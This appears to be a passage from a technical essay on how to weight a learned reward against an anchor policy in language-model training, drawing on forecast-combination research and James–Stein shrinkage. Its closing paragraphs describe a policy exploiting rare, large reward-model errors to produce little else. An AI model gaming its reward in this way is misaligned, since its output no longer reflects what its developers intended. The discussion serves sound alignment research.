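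*Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) compares estimated weights with a simple average in 9,015 groups of three forecasters from the American survey of professional forecasters. The members of each group had predicted economic growth for at least 15 of the same quarters. Elliott estimated the weights on the first two thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The simple average had the smaller error in 64% of the groups. When he added a third method, which averages whichever subset of the forecasters did best in the past, estimated weights came last in 59% of the groups and the simple average in 29%.

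Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with 6,648 groups whose members shared more than 40 quarters, and averaging did better in only about half of them. The longer records are a likely reason, since more data makes the estimated weights more accurate. But the groups overlap heavily in members and quarters, so neither study amounts to thousands of independent trials.

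Results from forecasting competitions also support fixed weights. In the first of the M competitions, which covered 1,001 data series, the simple average outperformed the individual methods. The review by Wang and colleagues reports that in the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts. These are strong results for methods that estimate no weights, though other entries beat them.

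### What a random weight costs

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to estimation error in the weights. The formula for the best weight treats it as a fixed number, but forecasters estimate it from a limited sample, so it would have been different with a different sample.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out what this does to the mixture. Let w be the estimated weight on forecast y₁, and w̄ its average over repeated samples. Then

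w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂ = [w̄·y₁ + (1 − w̄)·y₂] + (w − w̄)(y₁ − y₂)

The square bracket is an ordinary mixture with a fixed weight, and the last term comes from the randomness of w. Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased and that w comes from separate data, so that it is independent of them. The last term then averages zero and is uncorrelated with the bracket, so its variance simply adds to the error:

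error of the mixture = error with the fixed weight w̄ + var(w)·var(y₁ − y₂)

The penalty is large when the weight is unstable and the forecasts disagree.

If the same data shape both the weight and the forecasts, the mixture can also be biased, even when each forecast is unbiased. The bias equals cov(w, y₁ − y₂). This can happen if a reward model tends to receive more weight in the training runs where it scores answers too high. In simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, this bias was negligible, and the extra variance caused nearly all the loss of accuracy.

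In the running example, the reward has variance 4, the anchor has variance 1 and a bias of 1, and the best anchor weight λ\* is 2/3. Because the anchor is biased, the gap between the two scores does not average zero, so D, the average squared gap, has to replace var(y₁ − y₂). Here, D is 6. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the scores, the expected error is 1.33 + 6·var(λ̂).

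| Standard error of the estimated anchor weight | Expected mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.10 | 1.39 |
| 0.17 | 1.50, the same as equal weights |
| 0.33 | 2.00, the same as the anchor alone |
| 0.50 | 2.83 |

Equal weights therefore beat any estimated weight whose standard error exceeds about 0.17, the distance between 0.5 and the optimal weight of 2/3. A fixed weight λ₀ has an excess error of D(λ₀ − λ\*)², and an estimated one has an expected excess error of D·var(λ̂). D cancels when we compare them, so the fixed weight is better whenever it is closer to λ\* than one standard error of the estimate. A later section covers how many gold labels are needed to reduce the standard error to that level.

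By the same rule, a fixed weight can be a poor choice. If the anchor's bias were 5, the best anchor weight would be 0.13, and equal weights would do worse than any estimated weight with a standard error below 0.37.

Claeskens and colleagues ran simulations in which both things happen. They generated a series in which each value depends on the previous two, and made one forecast from the latest value and another from the value before that. They estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. The table gives the combined forecast's error variance in three of their settings. The ratios in the left-hand column follow from the formulas for their design.

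| Error variances of the two forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring covariance | Estimated, with covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| One about 1.3 times the other | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| One about 2.3 times the other | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts are equally good, estimating the full formula raises error by 3–4%. When they are very unequal, it reduces error by about 15%, even with only 30 observations. A simpler estimate, which weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance and ignores the covariance, adds almost no error in the first case and achieves most of the reduction in the second.

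This fits the three conclusions that Smith and Wallis drew from their theory and simulations. First, they expect a simple average to be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights. Second, they recommend that anyone who does estimate weights ignore the covariances and use inverse mean squared errors. Third, when there are many forecasts, a simple average introduces a small bias in the weights but avoids a larger estimation variance. The resulting gain was too small to matter in practice in their example, which came from an earlier study by Stock and Watson.

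The conclusion in favour of the simple average holds only if the best weights are nearly equal, as the bottom row of the table shows. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) points out that the central result of Smith and Wallis assumes the best weight is exactly one half, so an estimated weight can only match the average or do worse.

### How much there is to gain

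Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the possible gain from using the best weights is small. Elliott studied how large that gain could be. In the American survey, forecasters had similar error variances, and only one of 1,229 pairs of forecasters had negatively correlated errors. He therefore assumed equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative weights. Under these assumptions, the simple average has at most 11% more error than the best combination when there are three forecasts, and at most 25% more when there are four.

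Even these limits are reached only in the unlikely case where two forecasters make unrelated errors and the other forecasts add nothing to theirs. If those two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the limit for three forecasts drops below 5%. Elliott and Liao later drew correlations at random under similar restrictions, and in the vast majority of draws averaging did less than 5% worse than the best weights. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the expected loss from estimating the weights.

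When two forecasts have equal error variances, the formula for λ\* gives exactly one half, whatever their correlation, so there is nothing to gain from estimating the weight.

There is no reason to expect a learned reward and an anchor to be equally accurate. Suppose their errors are uncorrelated and the reward is unbiased, as in the running example. If one component has k times the mean squared error of the other, the error formula implies that equal weights produce (1 + k)²/(4k) times the smallest possible mean squared error.

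| Ratio of the two mean squared errors | Extra error from equal weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 203% |

At a ratio of 3, the average is exactly as good as the better component alone, and at higher ratios it is worse. Elliott's explanation therefore supports a fixed equal weight only if the developer has reason to think that the reward and the anchor are within a factor of about two of each other.

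Professional forecasters resemble one another partly because bad ones drop out. Qian and colleagues argue that much of the average's reputation for robustness comes from similar screening, since researchers usually build or select their candidate forecasts carefully before averaging them. The average can do badly when a poor candidate is included. In one of their examples, the outcome is βx plus unavoidable noise of variance σ², and the average combines a correct model with a forecast that ignores x. With plenty of data, the correct model's error is σ². Averaging the two forecasts halves the predicted effect of x, which raises the error to σ² + β²·var(x)/4. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the effect of x has a variance of 4, averaging doubles the error.

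In cases like this, the sensible aim is to match the best candidate, which Qian and colleagues call combining for adaptation. They contrast it with combining for improvement, where the candidates have different faults and a mixture can beat them all. Matching the best candidate takes less data than finding the best mixture. A method designed for one aim can easily lose to the simple average when the other aim suits the problem, and Qian and colleagues think that some reports of the puzzle come from this mismatch. Their own method includes the simple average as a candidate and uses it if it performs well. They also suspect publication bias, because researchers seldom draw attention to the simple average when it fails.

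The right aim in combining an anchor with a reward may depend on the task. When the reward comes from checking a maths answer against a key, it is close to the correct model in the example, and averaging in the anchor can only make it less accurate. When the reward comes from annotators' judgements of essays, both the reward and the anchor have real faults, so a mixture is more useful.

### Changing conditions and weak tests

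A weight that was best in the past may not be best now. If the relationships between economic variables shift, old errors are a poor guide to new ones, and a forecaster who uses only recent errors has fewer from which to estimate the weight. Stock and Watson's results fit this explanation, since the combinations that adjusted their weights to recent performance did worse. But such shifts can't fully explain the puzzle, because Claeskens and colleagues reproduced it in simulations where nothing shifted.

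*Corrected Forecast Combinations* finds that part of a combined forecast's error is predictable from information available when the forecast is made, so it can be corrected in advance. On the American survey, this correction made poorly performing estimated weights competitive again. This suggests that the weights' earlier problems were partly due to persistent errors that the usual estimation method ignores. But the correction requires seeing the outcome of one forecast before making the next, and a chatbot seldom gets an accurate measure of how good its last answer was.

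Frazier and colleagues question whether the usual comparisons could detect a better weighting. They simulated two forecasting models with a known best weight, fitted the models and the weight on half of each sample, and used a standard test to compare accuracy on the other half. When the best weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. This is because two mixtures of the same forecasts are very similar. The error curve is flat near its minimum, so even a sizeable change in weight alters the error only slightly, and noise in the forecasts obscures the difference.

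This explains why some studies find no significant gain from estimated weights, but not why the average has the smaller error in others, as it did in most of Elliott's groups. For AI developers, the finding is mainly a warning about small evaluations. A few hundred gold labels may be too few to detect a difference in performance between two anchor weights that differ by 0.25, but that would not show that the weights are equally good.

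Frazier and colleagues trace the puzzle to the habit of fitting each model first and choosing the weight afterwards. They find that fitting the models and the weight together, so that each model is fitted to improve the combined forecast, beats equal weights except in trivial cases. In a test on daily S&P 500 returns, this removed the puzzle completely. The equivalent for a language model would be to train the reward model inside the mixture while holding the anchor fixed, so that the reward model learns to correct the anchor's mistakes instead of predicting preferences from scratch. This extrapolates from their theory, and it would not help if the training labels were misleading.

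### What could "equal" mean?

A reward and a log-probability have no common unit, so a developer who wants to weight them equally first needs a convention for their scales. The Bradley–Terry formula provides one. On its scale, with a KL coefficient β of 1, a reward advantage of 1 for one answer exactly offsets another answer being 2.7 times as probable under the anchor. This equivalence depends on how consistent the annotators are. If they become more careless, the gaps between reward scores shrink and the anchor gains influence, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed. Some increase in the anchor's influence is appropriate when the labels are noisier, but nothing ensures that it is the right amount.

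Another option is to divide each score by its spread across answers to the same prompt and then weight the results equally. This needs no gold labels, and it shifts weight away from noisier scores because noise widens their spread. Suppose true values have a variance of 4 between answers, the reward adds noise of variance 4, and the anchor adds noise of variance 1. The reward's scores then have a variance of 8 and the anchor's a variance of 5. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the anchor 56% of the weight, but the best share is 80%. Rescaling shifts too little weight to the anchor because a score's spread includes real differences between answers as well as noise.

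Fixed, equal weights can still favor the more certain forecast when each component comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Wallis shows that an equally weighted logarithmic pool of normal distributions weights each forecast by the inverse of its variance, as the robot controllers of Rana and colleagues do. Ordinary reward models output only a single number, so developers can't use this result without first estimating the variance.

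### How developers set the KL coefficient

A basic KL penalty uses the same coefficient for every prompt. Lambert observes that developers have used many other ways of restraining the policy in one generation of models and dropped them in the next, after finding that they could simplify the set-up. The simplest method has lasted, which resembles the forecasters' experience, although convenience could explain this as well as accuracy could.

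The constants vary widely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a β of 0.02. By the conversion given earlier, this is an anchor weight of about 2%, and a reward gap of 1 offsets a log-probability gap of 50. The anchor has more influence than this weight suggests, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Two answers of 200 tokens differ by 50 if the anchor gives one of them a log-probability that is lower by an average of 0.25 per token. The InstructGPT team also rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text, to repair a loss of performance on standard language tests, and this second pull towards past behaviour needed its own coefficient.

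*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives a coefficient of 0.001 for the model's first training stage. The two projects scaled their rewards and averaged over tokens differently, so we can't conclude from the coefficients that DeepSeek trusted its anchor a twentieth as much.

A "fixed" weight usually means only that the coefficient stays constant during a run. If a developer tries five values and keeps the one that scores best in an evaluation, the developer has still estimated the weight, though from a short list of candidates. Cheng and colleagues likewise chose the constants for their controllers by trying a range of values. The forecasting record supports weights chosen before seeing any results, but provides little support for a constant tuned in this way. Borrowing a coefficient from an earlier project avoids estimation, but the coefficient carries over properly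 only if the new reward model has the same scale and similar accuracy.

Some early work let the coefficient move. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the anchor, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each step:

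β_new = β·(1 + 0.1·e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the policy has drifted 10% beyond the target distance, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. No step can change β by more than 2%. The controller measures distance, not accuracy, so it does not estimate the best weight. It replaces a fixed coefficient with a fixed target distance, which somebody still has to choose.

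Other methods vary the coefficient with the data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on annotators' comparisons without a separate reward model, and its β again controls how strongly the anchor restrains the policy. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) raises β when the policy already separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones by a wide margin, and lowers it when the margin is narrow. Setting β separately for each comparison made training unstable, so the method sets it for each batch from the average margin. The theory of random weights would predict this instability, since a margin from a single comparison is a very noisy basis for a weight. The margin also comes from the model in training rather than a gold label, so a large one may only mean that the model is confidently wrong.

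Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty serves no purpose because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Mistral's report *Magistral* (2025) adds that the policy drifted far regardless, and that keeping a copy of the anchor in memory was not worth the compute. Both projects mainly rewarded answers that a program could check. The formula for λ\* supports this choice, because a reward without error leaves the anchor nothing to correct, but it does not support dropping the penalty when the reward is a model of human taste.

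Setting the coefficient to zero removes the penalty but leaves the anchor with an implicit weight that nobody chose. Training still starts from the anchor, and the policy learns only from answers that it already produces with some probability. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach the solutions closest to the original model, even without a penalty.

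A fair comparison of fixed and estimated weights would choose the fixed weight in advance, fit the estimated weight on one set of gold labels, and test both on another. The SLOP experiment on school maths problems comes close, but its four models differed in quality, which favoured estimation, and it trained no policy. Cheng and colleagues trained policies and compared an adaptive weight with constant ones, but they had already tuned the constants on the same tasks. Neither experiment tests whether a developer training a language model on human preferences would get better results by estimating the anchor weight or by fixing it in advance.

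## The case for shrinkage

Shrinkage sets the anchor weight from the two sets of scores themselves, so it needs neither gold labels nor a good guess in advance, but the developer must know how noisy the rewards are. The method rests on a 1961 theorem by the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein. They showed that anyone who estimates three or more values at once can lower the expected total error by pulling all the noisy estimates part of the way towards a target. This works whatever the true values are, and the target can be any list of numbers that does not depend on the noise.

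### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose a reward model scores p answers, and its errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with variance σ². Write r for the list of rewards and a for the list of anchor scores, and assume for now that both are on the scale of true value. Srinath and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators*, describe the estimator for any target. With the anchor as the target, it is

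estimate = a + (1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖r − a‖²)(r − a)

where ‖r − a‖² is the sum of the squared gaps between rewards and anchor scores. Collecting terms turns this into the familiar mixture (1 − λ̂)·r + λ̂·a, with

λ̂ = (p − 2)σ²/‖r − a‖²

The formula therefore gives the anchor weight, which rises with the noise in the rewards and falls as the rewards and the anchor disagree more.

If ten answers have a noise variance of 1 and their squared gaps add up to 20, λ̂ is 8/20 and the anchor gets 40% of the weight. An answer with a reward of 5 and an anchor score of 3 then ends up at 4.2. If the squared gaps added up to 80, the anchor would get only 10%. If they added up to 5, the formula would give a weight of 1.6 and push every estimate past the anchor. Statisticians usually cap the weight at 1 to prevent this, and Srinath and Venkataramanan cite a proof by Baranchik that the cap lowers the error further.

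### Why it lowers the total error

Noise makes the rewards look further from the anchor, on average, than the true values are. If θ is the list of true values, each reward's noise adds σ² to its expected squared gap, so ‖r − a‖² averages ‖θ − a‖² + pσ². Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, approaches the formula through an "oracle", an imaginary statistician who knows how far the truth lies from the target. For p answers, the oracle would give the anchor a weight of pσ²/(‖θ − a‖² + pσ²), which is the share of the expected squared gap that comes from noise. In practice ‖θ − a‖² is unknown, but the observed sum of squared gaps, ‖r − a‖², estimates the whole denominator. This estimate is very poor with a single gap but fairly stable with many. James and Stein use it as the denominator and reduce p to p − 2 in the numerator to allow for the estimation error.

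The proof is short. Write x for r − a, and pull with an arbitrary strength c, so that the estimated gap is x − cσ²x/‖x‖². Expanding the square gives

total error = pσ² − 2cσ²·E[(r − θ)·x/‖x‖²] + c²σ⁴·E[1/‖x‖²]

where E stands for the average over the noise. By an identity called Stein's lemma, the average of normal noise multiplied by a function equals σ² times the function's average slope. The slopes of x/‖x‖² add up to (p − 2)/‖x‖², which leaves

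total error = pσ² − [2c(p − 2) − c²]·σ⁴·E[1/‖x‖²]

The square bracket is positive for any c between 0 and 2(p − 2), and it is largest at c = p − 2. The true values appear only in the last factor, which is always positive, so they affect the size of the gain but not its sign. With two answers the bracket is −c², and no amount of shrinkage is guaranteed to help. Oberst and colleagues describe a limit under which no combination wins at every level of bias, but that limit concerns a single quantity, so it doesn't rule out this gain from shrinking three or more together.

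The table applies these formulas to ten answers with a noise variance of 1. Using the rewards alone gives a total error of 10. The last column gives the error when the anchor weight is fixed at 0.5.

| Squared distance of the true values from the anchor | Average James–Stein anchor weight | Total error, James–Stein | Total error, fixed weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
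| 100 | 0.08 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 252.5 |

At a squared distance of 10, the fixed weight is optimal, so it beats James–Stein, which has to estimate the weight. When the anchor is bad, the fixed weight causes very large errors, while James–Stein gives the anchor almost no weight. A developer who chooses shrinkage gives up some accuracy when the anchor is good in order to avoid those errors.

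Empirical Bayes, in which the prior distribution is estimated from the data instead of assumed, leads to the same formula. If the true values scatter around the anchor scores with variance τ², Bayes' theorem gives the anchor a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²). The developer does not know τ², but the average value of λ̂ is exactly this weight. The estimator achieves 80% of the error reduction possible with a known τ² when there are ten answers, and 98% when there are a hundred. The errors need not be normally distributed. *James-Stein Estimation* (Brandwein and Strawderman, 1989) reviews exact results for other error distributions and argues that the improvement should be expected from several points of view.

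### An anchor with its own noise and bias

A trained anchor is itself an estimate, with noise and bias. Green and Strawderman (1991) extended the James–Stein formula to this case. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, write out the estimator, which has the same form as before, with the biased estimates as the target and a cap on the weight. They also give the model behind it. The unbiased estimates have noise of variance σ_u², the biased ones have noise of variance σ_b², and each biased estimate has its own bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance γ². The best weight on the biased estimates is then

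σ_u²/(γ² + σ_b² + σ_u²)

This is the earlier formula for λ\* with zero covariance and γ² in place of the squared bias. The denominator is still D, and ‖r − a‖²/p is an estimate of it. In the running example, the reward has variance 4 and D is 6, so with a hundred answers the weight would be about 0.65, close to the best value of 2/3.

Shrinkage can estimate λ\* without gold labels, but only by assuming that the reward is unbiased and that its errors are unrelated to the anchor's. Gold labels would have tested both assumptions. The formula lowers the anchor's weight whenever the gap widens, even if the gap widens because the reward model has started to overrate strange answers, which is when the developer most needs the anchor.

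Rewards may also be noisier for some answers than for others, so one weight may not suit them all. Rosenman and colleagues compared several rules using the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy in a randomised trial of 16,608 women and an observational study of 53,054. They drew 1,000 random samples from the data, estimated the therapy's effect on coronary heart disease in various subgroups, and treated the full trial's estimates as the truth. For trial samples of 8,000 women, the table gives the squared error of some of these rules as a percentage of the error from using the trial sample alone.

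| Subgroups | Observational estimates alone | Same weight for every subgroup | More shrinkage for precise estimates | More shrinkage for noisy estimates | Double shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 25 |
| 5 | 173 | 77 | 83 | 144 | 27 |
| 15 | 121 | 59 | 81 | 104 | 28 |
| 30 | 157 | 67 | 95 | 147 | 39 |

The same-weight rule and the rule that shrinks precise estimates more both come from Green and colleagues (2005). With two subgroups, p − 2 is zero, so neither rule shrinks the estimates. Of the two, only the rule that shrinks precise estimates more has a guarantee for ordinary squared error, even though that seems perverse. The same-weight rule has a guarantee only if errors in the noisier subgroups count for less. Shrinking noisy estimates more, the intuitive choice, did worse than no shrinkage in five of the seven sets of subgroups that the team tested at this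 sample size.

Rosenman and colleagues do not explain this result. It may have occurred because the observational estimates were most biased in the subgroups where the trial was noisiest. The same could happen with language models, since reward models may be least reliable on unusual answers, which are also the answers an imitation policy is most likely to underrate.

The last column shows the researchers' method, which applies two shrinkage factors. It first mixes the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its expected squared error, and then pulls the mixture towards zero. This version, which fits the two prior variances by maximum likelihood, beat the single-factor rules in every row. Zero is a sensible second target for medical treatments because many of them have little effect. A reward of zero has no special meaning, so the nearest equivalent for a developer would be to mix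 the reward with the anchor and then pull the result towards the average score for the prompt.

### Where the guarantee stops

James and Stein's theorem concerns the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. Suppose the anchor is right about nine of ten answers and underrates the tenth, an outstanding one, by 3.2. The anchor's squared distance from the true values is then about 10, and the squared gaps add up to 20 on average, as in the worked case. With 40% of the weight on the anchor, the expected squared error of each ordinary answer falls from 1 to 0.36, while that of the outstanding answer rises from 1 to 1.96. The total falls from 10 to 5.2, which suits a statistician estimating ten averages, but a developer may care mostly about the outstanding answer.

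Confidence intervals have the same limitation. Rosenman and colleagues built 95% intervals for their estimates that were 15–50% shorter than those from the trial alone, and average coverage stayed at or above 95%. They warn that coverage in a particular subgroup can be lower.

The theorem also assumes that the developer knows σ², though the proof allows for some error. Using half the true variance keeps three quarters of the gain, using double loses all of it, and using more than double makes the estimates worse than the raw rewards. The spread of scores across several reward models gives an estimate of σ², but it misses errors that the models share. The formula treats a shared error as a real difference from the anchor and preserves most of it.

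Errors are also not independent between answers. Ten paraphrases of one answer share most of their noise, so they provide far fewer than ten independent values, and λ̂ will be less stable than the theory suggests. An annotator's comparison also has only two answers, too few for the theorem to apply. A developer can avoid this problem by pooling answers to many prompts, but then the same weight must apply to prompts where the anchor is excellent and prompts where it is poor.

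Srinath and Venkataramanan address a similar problem with an estimator that divides the observations into clusters and shrinks each cluster towards its own centre. With two clusters, this estimator can be less accurate than the raw data, so they combine it with an ordinary shrinkage estimator and use the data to choose between them. For large p, the combination does about as well as the better of the two. In their simulations, it gave significant gains for a wide range of true values, even with only 50 observations.

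### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can improve reward estimates without changing which answer is chosen. If the target is the same number for every answer, such as the average reward for the prompt, shrinkage replaces each reward r with (1 − λ)·r plus a constant, which preserves the ranking for any λ below 1. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will therefore keep the same one. Shrinkage does give a more realistic estimate of that answer's value, which the raw reward tends to overstate.

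Shrinking rewards by a fraction λ changes a policy trained with a KL penalty, because the policy depends on the size of reward differences as well as their order. The optimum becomes proportional to π₀(y)·exp((1 − λ)·r(y)/β), which is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and raising β to β/(1 − λ). For example, shrinking all rewards by 40% is the same as multiplying β by 1.67. If the developer estimates λ separately for each prompt, prompts with noisier rewards get a stronger penalty. This equivalence follows from the formula for the optimum, not from experiments.

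Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. *Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes* (Said, 2017) gives the example of a film-rating website where the top film has ratings from only two users. Suppose the true values of answers vary around 5 with a variance of 2. One answer has a reward of 8 with a noise variance of 4, and another has a reward of 7 with a noise variance of 0.5. Empirical Bayes keeps a third of the first answer's lead over the average and four fifths of the second's, giving estimates of 6.0 and 6.6, so the second answer now ranks higher. This rule, which shrinks noisier estimates more, did badly in the larger medical samples. Its advantage depends on the prior being about right, and the James–Stein theorem doesn't guarantee that advantage.

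Shrinkage can also change the ranking when the anchor scores answers differently, as an imitation policy does. Suppose a new answer has a reward of 6 and an anchor score of 2, while a familiar one has a reward of 5 and an anchor score of 4.5. With 40% of the weight on the anchor, the new answer gets 4.4 and the familiar one 4.8.

To do this with a real policy, the developer needs anchor scores on the reward's scale, but log-probabilities are on a different scale. Srinath and Venkataramanan note that the general version of the theorem allows the target to be a line or plane fitted to the noisy data, provided that p − 2 becomes p − d − 2, where d is the number of fitted coefficients. A developer could therefore regress the rewards on the anchor's log-probabilities and shrink each reward towards the fitted line. The line has a slope and a constant, so d is 2, the numerator becomes (p − 4)σ²,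 and the method needs at least five answers. It needs no gold labels, because the regression uses only rewards and log-probabilities. If the rewards are unrelated to the log-probabilities, the line is flat, and the method shrinks the rewards towards their average without changing any ranking. This procedure is deduced from the theorem and has yet to be tried on a language model.

### Shrinking the weight itself

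Shrinkage also offers a compromise between estimated and fixed weights by pulling an estimated weight part of the way towards equality. Diebold and Pauly (1990) did this for forecasts by treating the weights as regression coefficients with a normal prior centred on equal weights. The pull is stronger when the data are less informative about the weights.

Suppose a developer estimates an anchor weight of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.2, and believes from other projects that the best weight is usually within about 0.1 of 0.5. If the prior's standard deviation is set to 0.1, shrinkage keeps 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20%, of the estimate's distance from 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.58. The calculation is easy, but it requires a record of the best weights in comparable projects, which few developers have.

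Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards a different target. Their prior weights come from each forecaster's past accuracy and are equal only when there is no record to use. The method then gives less weight to forecasters whose current prediction is far from the average prediction. It minimises

f(Σ w_i²(μ_i − μ̄)²) + κ·Φ(w)

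where w_i is the weight on forecast μ_i, μ̄ is the average forecast, f is an increasing function, and Φ measures how far the weights are from the prior weights. The number κ sets the strength of the pull, and Su and colleagues choose it by testing several values on recent data.

The method produced modest but consistent gains. On forecasts of Walmart sales by the 15 best teams in the M5 competition, its average error, relative to that of a naive forecast, was 0.335, compared with 0.351 for the simple average and 0.343 for the best method that used past accuracy alone. In the American survey of professional forecasters, it beat the simple average by about 3% for inflation, 4% for economic growth and 6% for unemployment.

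The choice of shrinkage target mattered a great deal. A regression that shrank the weights towards zero, without requiring them to sum to 1, had an error of 0.935 on the Walmart data, where it fitted 15 weights to 21 days of forecasts. Su and colleagues also tried Diebold and Pauly's method, which shrinks the weights towards equality, but left it out of their tables because it did worse than the best method based on past accuracy, so equal weights are not always the best target.

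The method behaves oddly with only two components. A reward and an anchor are always equally far from their own average, so the first term of the objective favours equal weights. If f(x) = x and Φ is the squared distance from the prior weights, the solution is

anchor weight = (h²·½ + κ·s)/(h² + κ)

where s is the anchor's prior weight and h is half the gap between the two scores. The more the reward and the anchor disagree, the closer this moves to equal weights. James–Stein moves away from the anchor instead, because it assumes that the reward is unbiased, whereas this method has no such favourite. A developer who suspects both components may prefer it, but nothing in the forecasting results tests it with two components of such different kinds.

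### Shrinkage in language-model training

Three recent methods use shrinkage to train language models or correct their rewards. Two of them apply it to the baseline in reinforcement learning. The model typically writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes answers with rewards above the baseline more likely and the rest less likely. The baseline is usually the average reward for the prompt, which is noisy when there are only a few answers.

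*Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pulls each prompt's average reward towards the average for the whole batch. It leaves out the answer under evaluation, which keeps the average training update unbiased. If v is the noise variance of a prompt's average and s is the variance of true average rewards between prompts, the batch average gets a weight close to v/(s + v). Suppose the variance of true success rates between problems is 0.10 and the average variance of a single reward is 0.15. If the model writes four answers to each problem, each problem's average uses the other three rewards and has a noise variance of 0.05. The batch average then gets about a third of the weight.

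Zeng and colleagues point out that the classical guarantee for normal errors does not directly apply to rewards for right and wrong answers, which are 0 or 1. They therefore derive the best weight without assuming a particular distribution. Their method reduced the variance of the training updates by 11–67% in four experiments and improved accuracy on maths benchmarks by a relative 2.3–5.5%. The weight on the batch average fell when the model generated more answers per prompt, as it should. In a further test with a reward model trained on human preferences, a small Llama model's win rate rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on one benchmark of open-ended questions and from 20.2% to 23.4% on one of creative writing.

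*EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the baseline towards a running average over the training history, partly to address a weakness in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt. If every answer to a prompt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. Under EBPO the baseline stays above zero, so the model is penalised for every failed answer. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

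| Answers per prompt | GRPO | EBPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.7 | 64.4 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 65.5 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| 32 | 62.9 | 62.4 |

The advantage disappears at 32 answers, when a prompt's own average is accurate enough. This fits the theory, but the 11-point gain at eight answers probably overstates the benefit. GRPO did worse with eight answers than with four, which suggests that something other than the number of answers changed its results by several points.

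Both methods change only the baseline against which training measures the answers to a prompt. This makes learning steadier, but it doesn't change how the answers compare with each other, so it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for annotators who use a narrower part of a 0–100 scale than others or give higher scores in general. The method fits a slope and an offset that convert the reward model's score into each annotator's rating, then shrinks both towards the population average. Raj tested it on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. A single conversion for everyone had a typical error of 25.52 points. Separate conversions reduced this to 23.73, and shrinking them reduced it to 23.33. Most of the 8.6% improvement came from treating people separately, but shrinkage reduced the data this required. Separate conversions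 needed 20 ratings per person to match the single conversion, while the shrunken ones beat it from five ratings but did worse than it at about three.

Shrinkage helped 71.9% of annotators and hurt 28.1%, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities whose views are far from the average. Raj also proves that shrinkage can't change which answer ranks first for an annotator as long as the slopes stay positive, and accuracy on pairs of answers was 68.34% with and without it. But the scale of the rewards mattered in training. In a test with a Qwen model, the unshrunken reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0, while the shrunken reward did not. The method did not transfer to every reward model, and it nearly tripled the error of one based on Llama-3-8B and trained to predict coherence.

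These three methods all shrink towards an average rather than an imitation policy. Zeng and colleagues use the average reward in the batch, Han and colleagues a running average reward, and Raj the average annotator. Each average is taken over the same kind of quantity that the method corrects, so it has the right scale and lies near the middle of the values. An imitation policy's log-probabilities have neither advantage, so good results with averages are weak evidence that shrinking rewards towards log-probabilities would work as well.

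## The case for treating the anchor as a limit instead of an average

Estimating, fixing and shrinking the weight all treat the anchor as a second estimate of an answer's value. On the fourth view, the anchor instead rules out behaviour for which the learned reward cannot be trusted.

Choosing the anchor weight to minimize mean squared error gives little protection against rare, large errors in the reward model. If the model overrates one strange answer in a million by 50 points, its mean squared error rises by only 0.0025, so the weight that minimizes the error hardly changes. But a policy that finds the strange answer during training may produce little else.

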